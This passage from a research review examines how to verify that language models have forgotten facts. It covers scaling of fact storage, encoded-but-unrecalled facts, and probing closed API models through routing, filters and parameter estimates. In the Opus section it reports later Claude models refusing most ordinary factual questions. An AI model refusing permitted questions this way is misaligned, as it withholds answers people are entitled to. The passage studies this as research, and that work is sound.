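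The 0.11 percent figure is reassuring, but it comes from a behavioural test with greedy decoding. A model that has learned to look facts up may answer badly when it can't look them up, even if its weights hold some of those facts. Raeesi and Roed did not use probes or relearning to check for this. A newer model of this type, *Co-LMLM* (2026), passes TOFU's forget-quality test after deletion without losing its other abilities. Its factual precision drops substantially with the database off.

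*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the facts in the network but trains it so that information found in only one source collects in neurons assigned to that source. Switching off those neurons closely matched retraining without the source, and in a test on the Harry Potter books the knowledge did not return under relearning. Information shared by several sources stays in the common part of the network, so a birthplace that appears in many documents would survive the removal of any one of them. Both designs also must be in place before training begins, so neither can certify removal from an existing ordinary model.

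## How knowledge of a fact varies with model size and family

To verify that a model has lost a fact, an examiner must first establish that the model knew it. For facts from original training, whether the model knew them depends on how many parameters it has and how often the fact appeared in its training text. Developers' choices also matter. Two models of the same size from different companies can differ in what they know as much as two models from one company when one is several times larger.

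### How many facts fit in a model

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage capacity by training models only on invented biographies. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. Specifying one of n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits, so a birth city from their list of 200 takes 7.6 bits, and a whole biography with its name takes about 50. They measured how much of this material models of different sizes could learn, and arrived at a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model the size of GPT-2 Small could store about five million such biographies.

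Models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training to reach that capacity. With 100 exposures, it fell to 1 bit per parameter. Storing each trained weight in 8 bits did not lower the capacity, but using 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. This fits the earlier experiment with BBC news articles, in which 4-bit storage lowered even the original model's score.

*How much can language models memorize?* gives a higher estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter, based on hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on increasingly large datasets until they could memorise no more. The estimate covers all the information a model holds about data with nothing to generalise from, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li counted only facts, so the two figures need not agree.

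Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model storing 2 bits per parameter could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain. This is a best case, because most real training text is about other things. When they mixed one part biographies with seven parts useless text, capacity for the biographies fell 20-fold if the model saw each biography 100 times, but only 1.3-fold if it saw each one 1,000 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a less optimistic estimate, that memorising every fact in the public database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

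### Why small models miss rare facts

Most facts are rare. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, analysed how often 65,026 concepts occur in an index of scholarly works. The frequency of the k-th most common concept was roughly

$$f_k \propto k^{-1.23}$$

so the concept in 1,000th place occurs about 5,000 times less often than the one in first place.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on web text mixed with biographies of 320,000 invented people. When biographies made up a fixed share of the text, the smallest models learned almost none of them, but above a certain size accuracy jumped to over 60 percent. More training did not make up for a lack of size. A 70-million-parameter model whose training text was 20 percent biographies still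 recalled almost nothing after about 3,000 exposures to each person.

Their explanation is that training reduces the total prediction error, so a model with limited capacity uses it wherever an extra bit of capacity reduces the error most. A small model uses its capacity for the common patterns of web text, while a larger model has room for the biographies as well. The share of biographies needed in the training data for the model to start learning them therefore falls as the model grows, approximately as a power of its size.

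All the biographies in the experiment were equally frequent, so the models learned them almost all at once. Real facts differ in frequency, and larger models should learn progressively rarer ones, so the number of facts known should rise more smoothly with model size. Even facts found in an encyclopedia may be too rare for a small model to learn unless they also appear in other sources. Gu and colleagues note that Wikipedia supplies less than 0.1 percent of the training text of OLMo 2, a model family with published training data.

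### When the training text is known

Most developers don't publish their training text, so researchers usually have to estimate how often a fact appeared in it. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) avoided this problem in *NanoKnow* by using nanochat, a family of small models trained entirely on a public collection of 97 million educational web pages. They took 14,180 questions from two standard datasets, Natural Questions and SQuAD, and retrieved up to 100 pages for each question. They searched these pages for the answer and had a language model check that the passage answered the question. They confirmed an answer in the collection for 66 percent of the questions from Natural Questions and 71 percent of those from SQuAD.

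The models with 1.9 and 2.2 billion parameters were more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared on over 50 pages as when it appeared on one to five. But even the 2.2-billion-parameter models correctly answered only 27 to 28 percent of the Natural Questions items whose answers were confirmed to be in the collection.

The 561-million-parameter models got at most 1.4 percent right, and frequency made no difference. Gu, Jedidi and Lin suggest that models this small lack the capacity to memorise the answers. However, accuracy was only about 2 percent even when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. These models may have been unable to answer questions at all, in which case their scores don't reliably show what they stored.

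### Predicting recall from size and frequency

Smith and colleagues combined size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. A model run both with and without step-by-step reasoning counted as two. The topics ranged from energy, with 8.6 million published works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked 8,913 references against scholarly databases. A reference gained points for each correct detail, such as the title or year, and lost points for each contradicted one. The researchers multiplied this total by a relevance score to get a quality score between 0 and 1. Smith co-founded the checking service, but the other authors validated it. During validation, the service never accepted a reference that human raters had judged to be invented.

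They fitted the formula to 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, all of them dense, meaning that they use every parameter for every word:

$$\text{quality} = \sigma\left(1.48\,\log_{10} P + 0.46\,\log_{10} S - 5.19\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of works on the topic. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the formula gives a quality of 0.46 on a topic with 100,000 works and 0.25 on a topic with 1,000. A tenfold increase in model size raises quality as much as a roughly 1,600-fold increase in the number of works.

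The formula is based on the idea that a model stores more concepts than it has independent directions in its internal states, so the concepts overlap and interfere with one another. Frequent concepts have a stronger signal, and larger models have less interference. Smith and colleagues present this as motivation for the formula, not proof of it, but another of their findings fits it well. Among the references that models recalled correctly, the median paper had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter base version, so the papers the larger model recalled were typically less cited.

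Size alone explained 42 percent of the variance in quality across the 384 combinations of model and topic, and adding frequency raised this to 60 percent. Within single families, size explained 74 to 94 percent. These figures are not directly comparable, because each within-family fit uses only three to six models, with one average score per model. When Smith and colleagues fitted a line to the average scores of all 16 models, size explained 79 percent. Staying within a family therefore improves the prediction less than the increase over 60 percent suggests.

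For three of the four families, quality rose by similar amounts with each tenfold increase in size: 0.218 for Mistral, 0.224 for Llama and 0.238 for Gemma. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.322. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters is 0.94 of a tenfold increase on the logarithmic scale, so the Llama slope predicts

$$0.322 + 0.224 \times \log_{10}\frac{70}{8} \approx 0.53$$

The two Llama models of that size scored 0.607 and 0.446, an average of 0.527. The prediction is very close to this average, but the gap between the two scores is as large as the slope predicts for a fivefold difference in size.

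Qwen3 had a steeper slope of 0.366, largely because its smallest model scored only 0.054. That model's references used only 62 first-author surnames, and "Smith" appeared under all 24 topics. It was generating text that looked like references rather than recalling papers. The slope therefore partly reflects the size at which Qwen3 models start to recall any papers, and with only three models, one score has a large effect on it.

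Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each word. Their recall seems to depend more on their total number of parameters than on the number used per word. Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick both use 17 billion parameters per word, but Scout, with 109 billion in total, scored 0.209, while Maverick, with 400 billion, scored 0.605. Allen-Zhu and Li's controlled experiments also suggest this. A model with 32 experts used 8.8 percent of its parameters at a time but stored only 1.3 times less than the dense models' capacity would predict.

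Rare topics remain difficult even for the largest models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on school dropout prevention in rural areas. Smith and colleagues calculate that a dense model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rarer topic. Their rounded coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are extrapolations far beyond the models they fitted.

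References are an unusual kind of fact. The test also lets each model choose which ones to give, so a poor score on a topic doesn't show that the model lacks knowledge of any particular paper.

### Qwen3.5 from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, asked about specific rare facts instead. They started from web pages that a standard quality filter would discard and looked for pairs that contradicted each other. For example, one page gives Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910 and another as 27 August. They ended up with 1,094 questions for which other public sources supported each version.

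Recall was complete if a model gave every version, partial if it gave only some, and a failure if it gave none or added a wrong answer. The table shows the results for the Qwen3.5 family with reasoning switched on.

| Parameters | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |
| 4 billion | 9.7% | 39.0% | 51.3% |
| 9 billion | 12.3% | 46.3% | 41.5% |
| 27 billion | 19.5% | 55.5% | 25.1% |
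| 35 billion | 21.0% | 55.9% | 23.0% |
| 122 billion | 28.2% | 57.2% | 14.5% |
| 397 billion | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% |

The share of questions on which the model gave at least one correct version of the answer and no wrong answer rose with model size from 19 to 91 percent. Nearly half of that gain came between 2 and 4 billion parameters, so a single figure for the gain per tenfold increase in size would describe this family poorly. Most of the largest model's answers were still incomplete. This makes removal harder to verify, because a model that has lost one birth date for a person may still hold another, and a test for only the first date would miss the second.

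Pan and colleagues also counted how many pages in their collection supported each version. Models were less likely to fail when more pages supported the more common version, and more likely to give both versions when more pages supported the rarer one. The page counts only approximate the models' training data, but the pattern is consistent with the results from nanochat.

Reasoning had little effect in this family. It raised complete recall by 0.7 to 4.4 percentage points in the models with 9 billion parameters or more and lowered it in the two smallest, by about seven questions at 2 billion parameters and four at 4 billion. These decreases are too small to support Pan and colleagues' suggestion that deliberation can lead a small model to drop the less prominent version.

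### Why families differ at the same size

In the test of scholarly references, Llama models scored above the trend across all families, while Gemma and Qwen models scored below it. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.322, far above the 0.054 of Qwen3 8B without reasoning and about the same as Gemma 4 31B, a model almost four times its size. Smith and colleagues attribute these differences from the trend to training procedure and data, which they could not examine directly.

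Controlled experiments show that training data can have effects of this size. In *Neurograf v1*, Rotaru (2026) trained five models with 160 million to 6 billion parameters on the same Romanian text. Their knowledge of Romanian facts and culture grew substantially with size. The largest correctly answered 70 percent of the questions about Romania in a 1,000-question quiz. RoLlama2-7B, a slightly larger model that other developers had adapted to Romanian, answered 53 percent correctly. Training data plausibly explains most of that gap, though the models also differ in other ways.

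*AFCS* (2026) further trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20 billion word pieces of text written to convey individual facts. The model's accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, rose from 23.1 to 29.8 percent, slightly above the 29.2 percent that the 32-billion-parameter model scored before any such training. Other kinds of synthetic text raised the smaller model's score to only about 26 percent, so the focus on facts seems to have mattered. *It's All Training* (2026) describes the extreme case, where the choice of source articles determines which facts a model can memorise, so a model trained on articles about elephants does not learn about giraffes from them.

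The way developers present the data may matter too. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with useless text, putting a special marker before every biography reduced the loss of capacity from 20-fold to 2-fold. A website's name could also act as a marker, helping a model learn which sources are worth memorising. Developers also differ in their use of distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to *The Future of Facts* (2026), Gemma 3 learned from an undisclosed teacher during its main training, and the smaller Qwen 3 models learned from larger ones after their main training. Nobody has shown that distillation accounts for these models' lower scores.

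Architecture is a less likely explanation for Llama's lead. Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-2's architecture stored 1.3 times as much knowledge as Llama's after 100 exposures to each fact, and that there was little difference after 1,000.

A family's offset may not carry over to other facts or later versions. Gemma 4 31B scored higher than Qwen3 32B on scholarly references, but on Pan and colleagues' questions it gave complete answers 11.9 percent of the time, while Qwen3.5-27B did so 19.5 percent of the time. The newer Qwen3.6-27B dropped to 10.2 percent. A model from another family, or another version from the same family, is therefore a poor substitute for a reference model that was never taught the fact.

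### Facts that are encoded but not recalled

All these studies count a wrong answer as missing knowledge. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested whether the knowledge was really missing. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One of these facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the Scottish band Love and Money.

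To test whether a model has encoded the fact, they give it the Wikipedia text up to the point where Paterson's name should appear and ask it to continue. They also give it the same text followed by a direct question. These prompts resemble what the model probably saw in training. To test recall, they leave out the text and ask four ordinary questions, two about which bassist formed the band and two in the reverse direction, about which band Paterson formed.

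Each model answers every question eight times, and another language model grades the answers. If c answers are correct and i are incorrect, the score for question q is

$$g(q) = \frac{c}{c+i}$$

A fact counts as encoded if g is above 0.5 for at least one of the two prompts that include the Wikipedia text. It counts as recalled if g is above 0.5 for all four ordinary questions. Calderon and colleagues test recall both with and without thinking, which is text the model generates to work through a question before answering. They test encoding only without thinking, so that a model can't pass by working out the answer from other facts.

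They tested 13 models: four versions of Gemini, five GPT models and Gemma 3 in four sizes. The table shows seven of them.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but never recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
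| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8% | 23.6% | 7.4% | 32.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded nearly all the facts. Without thinking, GPT-5 failed to recall 34 percent of the full set despite having encoded them, and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26 percent. Thinking reduced these shares to 12 and 11 percent.

The failures were concentrated among less popular facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5 percent of facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5 percent from the least-viewed fifth. Of those encoded facts, it recalled 84.6 percent from the popular pages and 63.3 percent from the unpopular ones. Reverse questions were also harder than direct ones. GPT-5 could answer direct questions for 82.9 percent of the facts it had encoded and reverse questions for 74 percent. When models could choose from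 four options, reverse questions were no harder, which suggests that the models had stored the connection but could not produce the answer unaided. Rewording a question made no significant difference in any model. An examiner may therefore learn more about an unmodified model by reversing a question than by paraphrasing it.

The definitions account for some of the gap between encoding and recall. A model has to pass only one of two tests to count as having encoded a fact, but all four to count as recalling it. The Wikipedia text, typically about 100 words, could also help a model guess. Calderon and colleagues used a language model to filter out facts that were easy to guess, but they had no model that had never been taught the facts, which would have shown how often guessing still worked.

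The effect of thinking is evidence that the encoding test detects a real difference between facts. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that were encoded but not recalled directly, and at most 20 percent of the facts that were not encoded. It also made these models more consistent, which would not happen if thinking only produced a wider range of guesses. The three larger Gemma 3 models lack this training. Prompting them to reason step by step made them more likely to give a correct answer at least once, but made their answers less consistent.

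In the Gemma 3 family, larger models encoded more facts and also recalled a larger share of the facts they had encoded. Recall without thinking rose from 6 percent of encoded facts at 1 billion parameters to 24, 37 and 47 percent at the larger sizes. Calderon and colleagues nevertheless conclude from this comparison that scaling increases what a model stores without necessarily improving its access to it. The share of facts encoded but never recalled did rise, from 13 percent at 1 billion parameters to 32 percent at 27 billion, but the larger models had also encoded far more facts.

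### Wrong answers from untouched models

A wrong answer is therefore stronger evidence that a fact is missing from some models than from others. By this test, GPT-5 had encoded 88 percent of the facts that it did not recall without thinking, compared with 63 percent for Gemma 3 27B and 14 percent for Gemma 3 1B. These percentages are for facts from Wikipedia, which models are especially likely to have seen. They may be much lower for facts about private people, like Ilsa Corven in the running example.

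This affects the choice of forget set. If a developer asks Gemma 3 27B ordinary questions without letting it think first, and selects only the facts it recalls, the selection covers 36 percent of the facts in WikiProfile. Another 40 percent are encoded but would not be selected. If the developer includes those facts anyway, the model will answer the ordinary questions wrongly both before and after unlearning, so the developer cannot use them to tell whether anything changed. An examiner could detect a change using prompts that include the source text, if they also test the original model with those prompts.

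A fact that a model encodes but doesn't recall also looks much like a suppressed one. Recovering a fact from an unlearned model shows that the fact was not removed, but not that unlearning caused the wrong answer, because the original model may have answered wrongly too.

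## Measuring a fact in closed API models

Outsiders often can't test a closed API model both before and after unlearning, because the provider decides which versions to offer and when to withdraw them. The model's answers also depend on refusal training, filters and sometimes a search engine, so they measure what the weights store less directly. Researchers can still learn a good deal by asking the model thousands of questions and comparing its scores with those of open-weight models.

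### What an outsider can run

| Test | Through a closed API |
|---|---|
| Questions, paraphrases, repeated sampling | Always |
| Log-probability of the right answer | Only if the provider returns probabilities |
| Relearning | Only if the provider offers further training of that model |
| Linear probe, logit lens | Never |
| Rounding or deleting weights | Never |

Providers that return probabilities usually list only the few most likely words at each position. In Kaleem's GPT-2 Small that was never taught the fact, the right city had a probability of about one in 8,000, so it would be unlikely to appear in a list of twenty. Such a list could show that "Lisbon" is no longer near the top after Ilsa Corven's name, but it could not distinguish ordinary ignorance from the extreme suppression that Kaleem found with full access to the probabilities.

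A customer could also run a relearning test by training the model further, but could not give the same training to a model that never had the facts, for comparison. The provider may also screen the training data, and its filters may still apply to the answers. The remaining option is to ask the model questions, but a customer cannot use any fixed list of questions to rule out a filter that detects their subject.

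### What comes between the weights and the answer

Some services pass sensitive questions to another model. According to the news article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 does this with questions about biology, chemistry and the life sciences. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, listed Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback in its test of Fable 5. An examiner who asks Fable 5 WMDP's biology questions might therefore be measuring Opus 4.8. A filter that blocks finished replies removes the fact from the output but leaves the model's weights unchanged.

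Web search can supply a fact that the model never stored, or replace the model's false answer with a correct one from a web page. An examiner should switch search off, but the provider may still run searches that the examiner can't see. One check is to include facts so obscure that a model could find most of them only by searching. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* reports that no model answered more than about 28 percent of its most obscure questions, which suggests that the providers were not using search to answer them.

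Providers can also change a model without announcing it. The same paper cites a study by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, who tested 31 services offering Llama models and found that 11 produced text with a different distribution from Meta's published weights. Storing the weights at lower precision is one possible cause, and the experiments with news articles showed that this can restore suppressed facts. Gao and colleagues could detect the difference because anyone can download Llama for comparison. With a closed model, an examiner can only repeat the questions later and compare the answers. Some answers will differ without any change to the model, because many providers don't guarantee identical replies even at settings meant to remove randomness.

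### Placing closed models on a line

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, by Bojie Li of Pine AI, estimates the size of closed models from how many obscure facts they can recall. A model can't work out what year a little-known museum opened. It has to store that fact, so a model that recalls more such facts should have more parameters.

The benchmark has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. Tier 1 includes a question about the capital of Norway, tier 5 one about the year the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded, and tier 7 one about the country where the mountain Tadekho Hill is. About 40 percent of the questions come from Wikidata. Another quarter ask for a computer scientist's research field and one piece of evidence, such as a paper or an employer. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions but could not reliably write hard ones, because it can only write questions about facts it has learned.

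Li removed 89 questions, nearly all of them ambiguous, and gave the rest to 201 models. A model's score A is its share of correct answers, averaged over the seven tiers. For 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the fitted line was

$$A = 0.159\,\log_{10} N + 0.242$$

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points, and size explains 91 percent of the variance in scores. Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67 percent of the variance and the parameters active for each word explained 41 percent. This agrees with the pattern that Smith and colleagues saw in two Llama 4 models.

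Release date made almost no difference to the score at a given size. Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, that score rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A line fitted partly on older models can therefore be used for newer ones.

To place a closed model on the line, Li solves the equation for N. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6 percent, so

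$$\log_{10} N = \frac{0.826 - 0.242}{0.159} \approx 3.67$$

and N is about 4,700 billion. The table gives the results for six closed models.

| Model | Score | Estimated parameters | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1–11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 3.0 trillion | 0.9–9.6 trillion |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.2% | 2.2 trillion | 0.7–6.9 trillion |
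| GPT-5.1 | 68.7% | 634 billion | 198 billion–2.0 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 236 billion | 74–753 billion |

The ranges extend about threefold in either direction. Estimates above a trillion parameters are even less certain because the line is fitted to only two open models of that size. A threefold change in size corresponds to just 8 points of score, so anything that lowers a model's score by 8 points, such as frequent refusals, cuts its estimated size to a third.

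The scores by tier are more useful for verification than the sizes. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered at least 95 percent of the questions in each of the first four tiers, 82 percent in tier 5, 58 percent in tier 6 and 22 percent in tier 7. Failing on a fact as obscure as those in tier 3 would be unusual enough to investigate, while failing on a tier 7 fact is normal.

Even for famous subjects, models know some kinds of facts better than others. For the most prominent Wikidata entities in the benchmark, models correctly answered 73 percent of questions about names and 47 percent of questions about years. Li's explanation is that thousands of texts mention a famous bridge, but few give its opening date.

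### Why later Claude Opus models scored lower

Anthropic's Opus models seem to shrink over time. The table gives their scores without extended reasoning.

| Model | Score | Estimated parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.1% | 892 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.5% | 1.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.6% | 538 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 236 billion |

Li's explanation is that the later versions refuse far more often. A refusal and a wrong answer both score zero, so a model that guesses gains points from lucky or half-remembered answers, which a cautious model gives up. On tier 5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15 percent of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85 percent. The overall score fell from 72.6 to 51.1 percent, which corresponds to a more than twentyfold difference in model size on the fitted line. Every question about a researcher also tells the model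 to say so if it doesn't know the person, which encourages caution.

Deducting points for wrong answers changes the picture. Li refitted the line with several penalties and estimated the sizes again.

| Points deducted for a wrong answer | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 trillion | 0.5 trillion |
| 0.5 | 1.5 trillion | 0.9 trillion |
| 1 | 1.2 trillion | 1.2 trillion |
| 2 | 1.3 trillion | 1.5 trillion |

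GPT-4.1 almost never refuses. Its estimated size is four times that of Opus 4.7 without a penalty and slightly smaller than Opus 4.7's with the heaviest penalty. The line fits the open-weight models about equally well in every row, so we can't use the fit to choose the right penalty.

The earlier versions' answers make it plausible that the later Opus models still store the facts, and Li treats the scores of models that refuse often as lower bounds. But this isn't proof, because removing the facts could lower the score by as much as training the model to refuse.

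### How the choice of questions tilts the scale

Li sorted the questions into tiers using six "landmark" models, from Qwen2.5 0.5B to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question is in tier 6 if Gemini 3.1 Pro answered it correctly and the next landmark down, Kimi K2.5, did not. Tier 7 contains the questions that every landmark missed.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is therefore bound to do well on tier 6 and badly on tier 7. It scored 94 percent on tier 6, compared with 67 percent for GPT-5.5. On tier 7 it scored 11 percent, while Gemini 3 Flash, a lighter model from the same family, scored 24 percent. If Li had used GPT-5.5 as the top landmark, tier 6 would consist of facts that GPT-5.5 knows, and OpenAI would have the advantage. Because of this bias, Li leaves the whole Gemini 3 family out of the size estimates.

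Li also dropped the questions that a smaller landmark model answered correctly and a larger one missed, which were about 15 percent of the candidates. Many of these were probably ambiguous. But model families differ in which facts they can recall even at the same size, so the rule may also have removed sound questions about facts the larger model lacked. That would make the remaining questions fit a single line better than facts in general do.

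The first version of the study, which put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters using a one-point penalty for wrong answers, had more serious problems. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis and found that the code raised any negative tier score to zero, although the paper said it did not. This raised the scores of small models, which guess wrongly most often, and so flattened the line. On a flatter line, the same gap in scores corresponds to a larger gap in size. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, many of them about researchers who share a name with someone else.

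Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC present this as a sign that the method is unreliable, not as a better estimate. Li agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models, and dropped the penalty in the revised version. In that version, estimates for GPT-5.5 still range from 1 to 4.9 trillion, depending on the combination of penalty and rounding. The finding that recall at a given size has not improved over time held in every check that Sturb and LawrenceC ran.

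### What shared mistakes reveal

Two models trained separately may both know that a town was founded in 1810. If both wrongly date it to 1837, they are more likely to be related. Li measures this on the 400 questions in tiers 5 and 6:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{questions on which both give the same wrong answer}}{\text{questions on which both give a wrong answer}}$$

Refusals don't count as wrong answers. Two models from different companies typically score zero, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro score 0.56. Li takes a score of 0.30 or more as a sign of shared weights, 0.10 to 0.30 as a sign of common ancestry (such as further training of the same base model), and less than 0.10 as a sign of separate training.

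This could help an outsider work out why a fact disappears between versions. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 scored 0.89, and Anthropic describes 4.1 as an update made by further training. If Opus 4 had stated Ilsa's birthplace and Opus 4.1 did not, 4.1 would probably have inherited much of what Opus 4 stored, so suppression would be a serious possibility. If the new version had instead been fully retrained, it might never have learned the fact.

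There is often little evidence for any one pair, especially when the models refuse often. The 0.89 comes from only nine questions. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 shared none of 15 wrong answers, which Li counts as a sign of separate training. But zero out of 15 is compatible with a true rate of up to 18 percent, and a rate that high would be well inside the range for common ancestry.

Similarity can also have other causes. GPT-5 and Grok 4, from different companies, gave the same wrong answer on 38 percent of 21 questions. Among some 14,000 pairs of models from different companies, a few will score high by chance. Training on another model's output can also spread its mistakes. Li gives this explanation for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, whose errors resemble those of four unrelated models. An error in the answer key would also make models look similar, because two well-informed models would both give the true answer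 and be marked as sharing a mistake.

### Scoring right answers and wrong guesses separately

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, keep refusals visible by counting them separately. Their benchmark for Artificial Analysis began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models have no search tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. If a model gets c of n questions right and i wrong, and leaves the rest unanswered or partly answered, its scores are

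$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{n} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{n-c} \qquad \text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{n}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of those it either answered wrongly or declined. In the first results, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39 percent, but Claude 4.1 Opus, at 36 percent, had the highest net score because it gave fewer wrong answers. Only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero, so, as Jackson and colleagues point out, a model that declined every question would have come fourth.

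In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) updated its *AA-Omniscience* benchmark, replacing questions that had become too easy and revising ambiguous ones. The new version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions, and most models score lower on it than on the old one. The table lists the leading models on v1.1 at the beginning of November 2026.

| Score | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
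| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 at lower effort, 67% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% |
| Hallucination rate (lowest first) | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

Of the two leaders, Fable 5.1 got 68 percent right, and its net score of 46 means that it got 22 percent wrong and left about 10 percent unanswered or partly answered. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and hallucination rate together imply that it got about 59 percent right and 5 percent wrong, and left more than a third unanswered or partly answered.

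If a right answer adds one point and a wrong answer subtracts w points, Fable 5.1 scores 68 − 22w and Carbon scores 59 − 5w. Fable leads when w is below about 0.5, and Carbon leads when it is higher. The net score uses w = 1, which suits someone choosing a reliable assistant, but there is no particular reason to use 1 when measuring stored knowledge.

These results don't show which model stores more of the facts. Carbon would know about 59 percent of them if it knew none of the answers it didn't give, and about 95 percent if it knew all of those answers. The same reasoning gives 68 to 78 percent for Fable 5.1, which is within Carbon's range. All four figures would be lower if some correct answers were lucky guesses. Artificial Analysis also tested Fable with its default fallback, so another model may have supplied some of the answers.

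A low hallucination rate is not evidence of knowledge, because a model can achieve one by declining to answer. On an earlier leaderboard that used the old questions, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1 percent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model so small that it presumably declined to answer nearly every question. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that accuracy rises strongly with model size but the hallucination rate does not follow size. Accuracy is therefore a better measure than hallucination rate for comparing knowledge, provided the models are about equally willing to guess.

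### Asking for everything a model knows

A benchmark with fixed questions covers only the facts that someone thought to ask about. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) instead tested 20 models on 500 randomly chosen Wikipedia subjects, asking for every fact they could give about a subject, written as subject, relation and object. For each subject, they collected reference facts from Wikipedia and up to 20 web documents.

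Precision is the share of a model's statements that the references support, and recall is the share of reference facts that the model's statements cover. The SVELA contest uses F1, which combines the two.

| Model | Access | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 67% | 26% | 0.378 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 71% | 25% | 0.370 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | 39% | 35% | 0.370 |
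| Kimi K2.5 | Open-weight | 53% | 27% | 0.356 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 58% | 25% | 0.345 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open-weight | 38% | 25% | 0.296 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Open-weight | 22% | 17% | 0.192 |
| GPT-5 Nano | Closed | 83% | 9% | 0.160 |

The best open-weight models recall about as much as the leading closed ones but make more unsupported statements. Every closed model except Gemini 3 Flash had higher precision than every open-weight model. Among the ten open-weight models, F1 rose with the logarithm of model size, with a correlation of 0.85.

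No model's recall exceeded 35 percent, partly because models leave out facts they know. Claude Opus 4.6 covered 17 percent of the reference facts at its lowest reasoning setting and 31 percent at its highest, presumably with the same weights. It returned nothing for 90 of the 500 subjects at the lowest setting, compared with 15 at the highest. An examiner who used one setting before a change to the model and another afterwards could easily mistake the difference between settings for forgetting or recovery.

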